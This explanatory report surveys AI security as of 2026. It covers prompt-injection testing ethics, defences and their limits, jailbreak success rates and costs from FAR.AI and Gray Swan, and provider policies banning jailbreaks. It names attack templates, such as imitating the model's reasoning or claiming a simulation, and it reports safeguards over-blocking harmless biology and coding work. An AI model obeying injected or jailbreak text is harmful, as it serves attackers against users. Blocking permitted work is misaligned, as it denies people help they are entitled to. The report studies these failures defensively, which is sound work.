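Someone testing a jailbreak can often do it alone in one account, and the provider's consent covers most of what happens. A test of indirect injection needs a victim. If the tester sends the email to a real person's mailbox, the provider may have agreed to the test, but the mailbox's owner and the people whose messages are in it haven't. The provider can waive its own rules for a tester, but it can't consent on its customers' behalf to a stranger reading their mail.

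Testers can avoid the problem by playing every part themselves. They need one account for the stranger and another for the victim, a mailbox of invented messages, and an address of their own to receive whatever leaks. A test page on the open web could hijack someone else's agent, so the text should be somewhere that only the tester's agent will go. The vending machine was on OpenAI's own premises, but the company doesn't say whether the customer whose order disappeared had agreed to take part.

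Large contests use simulated victims to avoid harming real ones. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for providers, ran an indirect injection contest in October and November 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that entrants attacked agents in closed environments, which Gray Swan had first tested for ways out. The rules required a human to be in charge of any AI agent that took part, and barred people who ignored an agent that misbehaved.

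In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for tests on its live products. It pays for injections that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time. Anyone testing an agent's connections to outside tools must also obey the terms of the companies that provide those tools.

### Defences and their limits

Providers train models to rank instructions by source. The operator's rules outrank the user's requests, and a request in an email or a web page has no authority of its own. OpenAI does this partly by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded when an attack works, and a defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. If defenders didn't have to finish the task, they could do well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which OpenAI uses to train its products.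 An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The weakness of this defence is that a model learns from the attacks its developers have thought of or generated. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At that rate, an attacker with 15 attempts could expect to succeed in at most about 3% of scenarios. The estimate was 8.5% with attacks that Gray Swan had collected from public contests, evidently because OpenAI's training had prepared the model less well for attacks developed outside the company.

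A provider can also screen what the model reads. Anthropic runs what it calls probes on tool results to flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Simpler filters look for known phrases, but David C warns against relying on them because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. Marking untrusted text more clearly can also help, though it too only makes an attack harder.

Anthropic tested its probes on coding tasks using an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which had trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked and made 200 attempts at each. The probes cut the success rate of attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Results for other models were weaker. For Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the rate fell only from 40.30% to 37.51%.

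Restricting what the model can do is more dependable, because ordinary code can enforce the restriction. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading strangers' email could then not forward anything, however persuasive the email was. But many people want an assistant that can both read and answer messages, which the rule would prevent. The rule also leaves some harm possible, because an assistant that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, and the attacker needed only that ability to make someone miss a deadline.

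An agent can also ask the user before doing anything consequential. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop for approval, such as before purchases and certain messages. It tested the policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. These problems are not the same as injections but can lead to the same losses. Unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% with Astra, and Astra's rate of leaking data didn't fall. Asking also works only if the user notices something wrong. A request to forward a few messages may look reasonable to someone who expects the assistant to deal with email, and people who have to approve requests all day may stop reading them.

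Anthropic combines several of these defences in a setting called auto mode. Probes examine incoming content and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. In tests on 110 browser environments with ten attempts at each, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 worked without these safeguards and none worked with them. However, the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

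A safeguard against one kind of attack can also weaken protection against another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for dangerous requests about hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tests with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests. All the successful injections were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against malicious users had therefore made these tasks more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The effect didn't appear in its tests with Gray Swan's contest attacks, where both models were about equally resistant.

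### How often attacks succeed

Two large public contests produced very different figures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. The later contest, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, had fewer entrants but a stricter definition of success. In most scenarios, a program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model then judged whether the final answer hid the action. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tested newer models on attacks from Gray Swan's contests.

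| Test | Attempts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | About 1.8 million in total | The agent broke a chosen policy | 27.1% indirect, 5.7% direct |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 in total | Harmful action, usually with concealment | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | 15 per scenario | At least one attack worked | 1.0% |
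| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 15 per scenario | At least one attack worked | 8.5% |

The rates in the first row can't be shares of all 1.8 million attempts, because the contest's successes, about 62,000, were only 3.4% of that total. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is more informative than either rate. It was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. Developers had probably put more work into training models to resist hostile users than hostile documents.

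The last two rows are not a fair comparison between companies because the test conditions differed. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic left out its protections against injection but kept its other classifiers, and the sets of attacks differed slightly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced the release of a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, in November. It is fairer to compare each model with the same company's previous one. The rate over 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.5% for Fable 5, so both companies have made progress.

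A low rate per attempt can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5%, the best result in the 2026 contest, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. But real attempts are not independent, since some tasks are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the formula, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the actual figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. A single success rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a particular product.

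Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because entrants could see the conversation beforehand and knew which action they needed to cause. Most real attackers know much less. But the bound seems to hold only for human attackers. In OpenAI's copy of the contest, the AI attacker GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

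More capable models were not reliably safer in the 2026 contest. The correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its rate of successful attacks was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Many models shared some weaknesses. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The few attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant will open an email can therefore design an attack for the most resistant one and still have a good chance of success on the others.

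## How well do safeguards hold against attack in 2026?

The best-defended models of 2026 resist the jailbreaks that are easiest to obtain, but an attacker can break some competing models for less than $300. Stronger safeguards also tend to block more harmless requests, and even the strongest probably have undiscovered flaws.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The most direct comparison is FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in June and July 2026. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were requests for technical information that was dangerous in itself, and two outside experts reviewed each one. The rest were less technical but openly malicious. The researchers drafted many of the requests with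 a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro and rated the drafts with open-weight models, because commercial models often refused.

Trying all 1,500 combinations of techniques on every request and every model would have taken over two million prompts, so the researchers filtered the combinations in stages. They first tried each one on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them against a given model, they tried it on 24 more. If it passed again, they tried it on all 72. A combination that succeeded on more than three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain. The test took several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

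Automated judges counted an answer as a success only if it complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details the researchers had listed in advance. According to human labels on 600 of the answers, the judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so the published counts are probably too low.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
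|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

One experienced red-teamer designed all 500 expert combinations, and 77% of them were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5. The random and expert attacks did best against the same models in the same domains (rank correlation 0.93), so expertise seems to have made the attacks more efficient without exposing different weaknesses.

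Neither of the weaker models had a universal jailbreak in biology. The $58 cost of attacking Grok 4.5 is an average over jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement describes the attack as working in every domain, but the figures in the technical report contradict this.

Separate classifiers that block requests probably explain much of this exception. When Timm and colleagues sent the technical biology requests without any jailbreak, Google's system blocked 97% of them before Gemini could answer, and the system around Grok blocked 81%. Neither blocked any of the cyber requests at that stage. Anthropic's system blocked every request in all five domains. But early blocking can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's system blocked less than 3% of the chemical requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, so its other safeguards must have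 stopped the attacks.

FAR.AI also used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds tested can reliably make it give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several companies already use the defences needed to pass and have described them publicly, so providers can't plausibly claim that the standard is unachievable. Failing is more informative than passing, because the test leaves out automated search and other attacks that adapt to the target.

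### How to put a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated each average price in the table by dividing what it spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so spending $600 to find ten would give a price of $60. For cyber attacks alone, the average for Grok 4.5 was $24.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what such a person would spend:

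cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds

A candidate is one combination of techniques. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each attempt costs 4 cents and one candidate in 100 is universal. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Five candidates in 100 pass this check. The attacker tries each of those another 95 times, for a total of 103, which is about how many attempts it takes to be fairly sure that a jailbreak is universal. This averages 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate, which costs 51 cents, or $51 for 100 candidates. Without the first check, trying all 100 candidates 103 times each would cost $412.

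The researchers then raise the estimate if the successful candidates resemble each other. Ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ideas, because an attacker who starts in the wrong place misses every variation. If this correction doubled the cost, the attacker in the example would pay $102. A universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206 by this method instead of $24. The dollar amounts are sensitive to the method, but the ranking of the models stayed the same with every setting the researchers tried.

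The $14,000 price for jailbreaking Fable 5 is a statistical minimum, because no jailbreak succeeded in the test. When a test produces no successes, one can be 95% confident that the expected number was no more than about three, so Timm and colleagues calculate the price as if there had been three. Testing twice as many candidates without success would have doubled the minimum. It therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same minimum for biology.

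These prices cover only the prompts, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the attacker's time and the cost of replacing any accounts that the provider closes. The researchers checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. They also tested only conversations, and a model working as an agent may be easier or harder to jailbreak.

### Newer models and changing safeguards

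All four companies have released newer models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds. The estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was 1.4% for help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The estimates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. These attacks have to work only once, so a model can have a rate above zero without having a universal jailbreak.

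Gray Swan ran a public contest in November, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the entrants succeeded at least once.

Two Chinese models did far worse in other tests by FAR.AI. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026), and a published jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that Kimi complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when the prompt included one short piece of added text. A test using only direct requests would have made Kimi look about as safe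 as its best competitors.

Rankings differ from one test to another. The security company F5 ranks Grok 4.7 third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. However, SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous biology questions fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, regularly gives a range of models the same 542 biology prompts because providers adjust their safeguards after release. It had earlier seen Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous questions rise from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google had added or tightened a classifier. A score from a model's launch may therefore be out of date.

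One layer of safeguards can also fail unnoticed because another layer blocks the same requests. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking the model to help evade this screening. With their biology classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. With the classifiers on, OpenAI's system blocked every request, so a test of the complete product would have missed the problem. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of the requests without the classifiers.

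### Classifiers trained on written rules

Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic first used its constitutional classifiers on a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its own layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July.

A constitution, in this sense, is a set of plain-language rules for what a classifier should block and allow. It might forbid help with growing a dangerous virus but allow questions about how vaccines work. In the original method, Anthropic had a language model write many examples of both blocked and allowed content, then trained the classifier on them. If the classifier makes a certain kind of mistake, staff can rewrite the rule, generate new examples and retrain it without waiting to collect real conversations.

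In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version designed to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four people got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The current classifiers use much more detailed rules. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers try to distinguish.

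| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking in | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

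The categories depend partly on what other widely available models can do. Finding a software flaw is a low-risk use if those models can find it too, but a high-risk use if they can't. The same request could therefore become acceptable as competing models improve.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

No classifier sorts every request correctly, so the provider has to decide how to handle uncertain cases. One can think of the classifier as scoring each request by how harmful it looks, with the provider choosing the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's safety margin comes from choosing a low threshold.

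Because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, stopping slightly more harmful requests can mean blocking many more harmless ones. In a hypothetical set of a million requests, 100 are harmful. With a high threshold, a classifier stops 90 of these and blocks 5,000 harmless requests. With a lower threshold, it stops 99 but blocks 50,000 harmless requests. The provider therefore blocks 45,000 more harmless requests to stop nine more harmful ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine would have helped somebody make a biological weapon, but not if they would only have produced offensive jokes.

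The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks. A trick that makes requests look slightly safer will mostly unblock those already close to the threshold, but an attacker has to disguise a clearly harmful request much more to get it through.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, and it considered all the jailbreaks reported by June 30 minor. Findings by Amazon researchers led to the model's suspension in June. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

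### What false positives cost

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Someone drafting letters might never have noticed them, but a biologist could hardly use the model because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. SC Media reported that security researchers also complained that the safeguards blocked harmless work.

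Users whose requests go to a weaker model still lose something. The loss is fairly easy to measure by comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, because they are the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, as paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, although the tasks weren't about cyber attacks.

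More precise rules can make safeguards interfere less with harmless requests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Patients and doctors benefited most, because Fable 5 could now help interpret lab results and symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

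SecureBio independently tested Claude Opus 5.5, whose safeguards are similar to Fable 5.1's. On October 29, the model answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline biology questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. A week later, it answered 56.7%. It refused about 99% of the hazardous questions both times, so at least some of the earlier false positives had been unnecessary. Grok 4.7, by contrast, answered at least 97% of the harmless questions but also about a fifth of the hazardous ones.

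Published results often omit how frequently safeguards block harmless requests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies use shared benchmarks and report false-positive rates alongside refusals. It also recommends separate results for each version of a product, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. An index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The index gives refusals more weight, which seems reasonable because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

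Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard to reduce false positives. It covered requests about developing advanced language models and did not tell users when it had acted. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible and called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff". When a safeguard is hidden, users who get a worse answer don't know why, so they can't complain about the mistake or take the question elsewhere.

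### Bounties and government tests

Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak. This adds to FAR.AI's result, which came from fixed prompts, because people can adapt an attack after seeing it fail. But we can infer little about the participants' skill or effort from the number of hours. Anthropic's 2025 prototype withstood three times as many hours, but participants in a public test of a less restrictive version then found a universal jailbreak in about a week.

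The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had more success as an attacker. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though they were becoming harder to find. For biological misuse, its experts took about ten minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. AISI researchers also developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that Anthropic later tried on its own classifiers. All these results concern models older than Fable 5.

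Well-defended models have become harder to attack, though the evidence is difficult to compare because it comes in different units, such as expert hours, dollars and success rates. The change has been large enough to influence some specialists' views. Gleave, who has worked on the problem for a decade, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending models against people who want to do as much harm as possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

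In its September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It had widened the safety margin again because the model was better at hacking, but said the classifiers now produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. If both are true, the classifiers must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since a wider margin alone would have increased false positives.

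### Is perfect resistance impossible?

Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and compares this to the fact that no software is free of vulnerabilities. Nobody has proved the claim, and it can only be true of models that remain useful, because nobody could jailbreak a model that refused everything.

AISI's record and the success of automated search are strong evidence for that version in the models tested. But past failures can't show that every future system will have a flaw, and flaws that nobody can find in practice would matter very little.

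A better argument is that some harmful and legitimate requests are the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both examples in explaining its biology safeguards. An attacker who asks the same question as a researcher doesn't need to disguise it, and training can't teach a model to tell the two apart when the text is the same. The provider must then refuse both, help both or find out who is asking.

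Sceptics conclude that safeguards will fail against the attackers who matter most. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that Fable 5's protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades". Maor saw value in slowing attackers down, but doubted that this would stop those with the time, money and motivation to keep trying. That is surely right about a government's weapons programme, which could easily pay a $14,000 bill.

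Most would-be attackers are not governments, though, and safeguards that take more effort to break can stop some of them. Some will give up, and others will fail so many times that the provider notices their accounts. A longer search also gives the provider's own testers more time to find the same flaw first. The benefit depends on the other safeguards, because an attacker who can keep failing without losing an account will eventually find any flaw that an automated search can find.

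AISI has proposed a way to estimate how much this extra effort reduces risk. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* accompanies an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the example, a developer measures how much effort evading its safeguards takes, then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would prevent. The developer can repeat the calculation when somebody finds a new jailbreak. It can only roughly estimate who the attackers are and how persistent they would be, but these estimates let it assess how much risk remains without having to prove that its safeguards are perfectly secure, which it could not do.

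Raising the cost of attacking one model also does less good if attackers can get the same help from another. Someone seeking advice on chemical weapons in July 2026 had little reason to spend $14,000 on Fable 5 when a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost far less. A provider's safeguards therefore matter most for abilities that poorly defended models lack, and only until those models gain them.

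## Why do providers forbid jailbreaking even by people who mean no harm?

When safeguards can make attacks harder but can't prevent them, they work better if the provider can stop people who keep trying. Usage policies give providers the right to do that, and most forbid jailbreaking itself, whatever the user's purpose. A user who tries a jailbreak only to see whether it works breaks the same rule as someone who uses one to steal.

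### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. "Intentionally" means the user meant to get past the guardrail, so a good motive does not exempt them from the rule. Someone who bypasses a guardrail by accident hasn't broken this rule, and Anthropic says that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

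OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either. The ban on unsolicited testing is arguably broader than anything in Anthropic's rule. A researcher who sends a hundred plainly worded harmful requests to see how many the model refuses has tested the model's safety without an invitation, even though they haven't circumvented anything. OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" as long as nobody uses the results to train a competing model, but it doesn't explain how evaluation differs from safety testing. A copy of the *Usage policies* from October 2025 contains the same two bans.

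SpaceXSI (2026), the maker of Grok and formerly called xAI, bans jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection outright in one part of its policy, but another part lets people circumvent safeguards if they belong to "an official Red Team" or have written consent. An earlier version from xAI required the company's "official blessing", which testers might have had trouble proving they had.

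Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits circumventing safety filters, for example by manipulating a model to contravene Google's rules. Cohere's *Usage Policy* (2024) lists jailbreaking and prompt injection among prohibited uses. Meta's terms for developers who use its models through an API forbid evading content filters, according to the August 2026 version archived by ConductAtlas.

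In its terms for the consumer assistant Copilot, Microsoft (2025) forbids "jailbreaking" and "prompt-based manipulation". Its 2025 code of conduct for business customers has no such general ban, and it requires these customers to test the applications they build. They may also produce otherwise forbidden content while testing Microsoft's models, if they follow its rules for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

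| Provider | What it bans | Written exception | Penalties it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails | Prior authorisation | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination |
| OpenAI | Unsolicited safety testing, circumventing safeguards | Case by case, for one partner, use and set of conditions | Loss of access, "other penalties" |
| Google | Circumventing safety filters | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or a large public benefit | Notice, then possible restrictions for repeated violations |
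| Cohere | Intentionally bypassing restrictions | Specific authorisation, or security research that follows its disclosure policy | Restriction, suspension, termination |
| Microsoft, consumers | Jailbreaking, prompt-based manipulation | None in the Copilot terms | Limits, suspension, permanent loss of access |
| Microsoft, businesses | No general ban | Testing within its penetration testing rules | Loss of access |
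| Meta, programming interface | Evading content filters and other technical safeguards | Express permission | Limits, suspension or termination without notice |
| SpaceXSI | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, prompt injection | Official red team or written consent | Suspension, termination |

Google's exception is broadly worded, but the policy gives no way to apply for it. A tester with a good scientific reason can't know beforehand whether Google will accept it, so the exception offers less protection than a narrower one that the tester can get in writing. Microsoft's *Policies* for consumers have a similar problem. Microsoft makes some exceptions for content that matters to research or education, but it lists jailbreaking as misuse of the service. An exception for content may not excuse the way someone obtained it.

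Exceptions for security research are also easy to misread. Anthropic allows such research on computers that the researcher owns or has permission to test. If a bank hires a consultant to break into its network, the consultant may use Claude for the job but may not jailbreak Claude to get better help, because the bank can authorise attacks only on its own network. Another line in Anthropic's policy, read literally, forbids using Claude to get around other companies' guardrails, and that line doesn't mention authorisation.

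### What a violation can cost

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot can lose access to more than that chatbot. Google may restrict a user's whole Google account, which may hold years of email, for repeated violations of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, according to the policy's help page. Microsoft reserves the right to revoke access to Copilot, and potentially to all its other services, without notice. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account, and a colleague who lends them one also breaks the policy.

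Businesses can face consequences for what their customers do. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company can block an individual customer of a business that uses its models, currently for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI can't yet reverse such a block for one person. If a business has repeated violations, everyone in it can lose access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind a business and its users to the usage policy. A business therefore has a reason to stop customers from jailbreaking its help desk, even if they only get it to produce mildly rude text.

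Penalties are hard to predict because the policies mostly list what the provider may do. A curious user could receive anything from a warning to a permanent ban. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI now let users appeal or ask for a review, but only after they have lost access.

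### The reasons providers state

Providers say little about why they forbid jailbreaking, so most of the explanation has to be inferred from where they place the ban. OpenAI lists it under "Protect people", alongside threats and weapons. Google includes it among threats to the security of its services. Microsoft tells Copilot users not to damage the company's ability to provide Copilot to them and others, and SpaceXSI also describes jailbreaking as harming the service.

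The providers therefore state two aims, to prevent harm to people and to protect the service. Neither obviously requires a ban on harmless users.

Harmful output can do damage whatever the motive of the person who asked for it. The clearest case is sexual material involving children. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* points out that creating it is illegal in the United States, so red-teaming a model with it is illegal too, even if the material is simulated. A working exploit is a less clear case because the danger depends on who gets it. A careless tester might leave it in a shared folder or post it online to prove that the jailbreak worked.

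If a curious user who means no harm reads a jailbroken answer and deletes it, usually nobody gets hurt. Microsoft (2024) argued that jailbreaks "should not have an incident severity of their own", and that severity should depend on the consequences. It treated harmful content seen by only one user as a limited incident, and a jailbreak that makes a system take automated actions or show its output to other people as more serious. By this standard, the curious user's jailbreak hardly matters, but the same technique could matter a great deal if used on an agent with access to other people's files.

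Providers ban harmful uses separately, so someone who uses Claude to design a chemical weapon breaks Anthropic's policy with or without a jailbreak. The ban on jailbreaking matters most when the attempt fails or when the user only wanted to see whether it would work. Those cases produce little or no harmful output to justify the ban.

Protecting the service is a weaker reason for banning individual attempts. A jailbreak typed by hand uses about as much computing power as any other message. An automated search that sends many thousands of prompts uses far more, but limits on the number of requests would deal with that. Indirect damage is more plausible. The Amazon researchers' technique, for example, led to a stricter classifier that blocked more harmless requests, though it also exposed a gap that someone with worse intentions could have found.

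### A detector that cannot see motives

The best reason to ban jailbreaking even by people who mean no harm is that providers' detectors are based on what users do, and a tester does much the same things as an attacker. Providers mostly leave this reason unstated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million accounts. Attackers hold 100 of them, and another 20 belong to well-meaning testers who try the same techniques without permission. The provider's detector catches 99% of both groups and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

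| Group | Accounts | Chance of a flag | Flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 99% | 99 |
| Well-meaning testers | 20 | 99% | About 20 |
| Everyone else | 999,880 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

The detector is very accurate by most standards, but only about one in eleven flagged accounts belongs to an attacker. Staff can probably clear many of the ordinary users by reading their conversations. For instance, a nurse who asked about overdoses will usually have asked about other parts of the job too. The 99 attackers and 20 testers remain, and all of them did try to get past the safeguards.

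A more sensitive detector wouldn't separate attackers from testers. If it caught every attacker and every tester, it would add one attacker to the list but still not show anyone's motive. Asking people wouldn't help either, because if all 119 said they were testing, only about one in six would be telling the truth.

Advance permission solves this problem, at least in principle. If the 20 testers have registered their accounts and explained their plans, the provider can check the flagged accounts against its list of testers and focus on the other 99. The list has to exist before the test because an attacker who is caught can invent a research project in a few minutes.

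This is a good argument for requiring permission, but it doesn't settle how providers should treat someone who tests without it. A provider could warn people before closing their accounts. It could also consider whether they reported what they found, since an attacker has little reason to report a jailbreak that works. Waiting for a report is risky, though, if the person has just obtained a working exploit.

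### Whether harmless testing hides real attacks

A related argument is that attackers could hide among casual testers if providers tolerated casual testing. Suppose that the provider in the example lifts its ban and the number of testers rises from 20 to 200. The detector flags 198 of them. Once staff have cleared the ordinary users, attackers make up a third of the remaining flagged accounts, down from 83%. Each attacker might then have longer to work before anyone looked closely.

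The effect is much smaller if staff can't easily rule out the ordinary users. The attackers' share of all flagged accounts falls only from 8.8% to 7.6%, because the thousand or so false positives still outnumber everyone else. Halving the false-positive rate would remove about 500 flagged accounts, more than removing every tester would. A provider worried about attackers going unnoticed among the other flagged accounts might therefore do better to improve its detector first.

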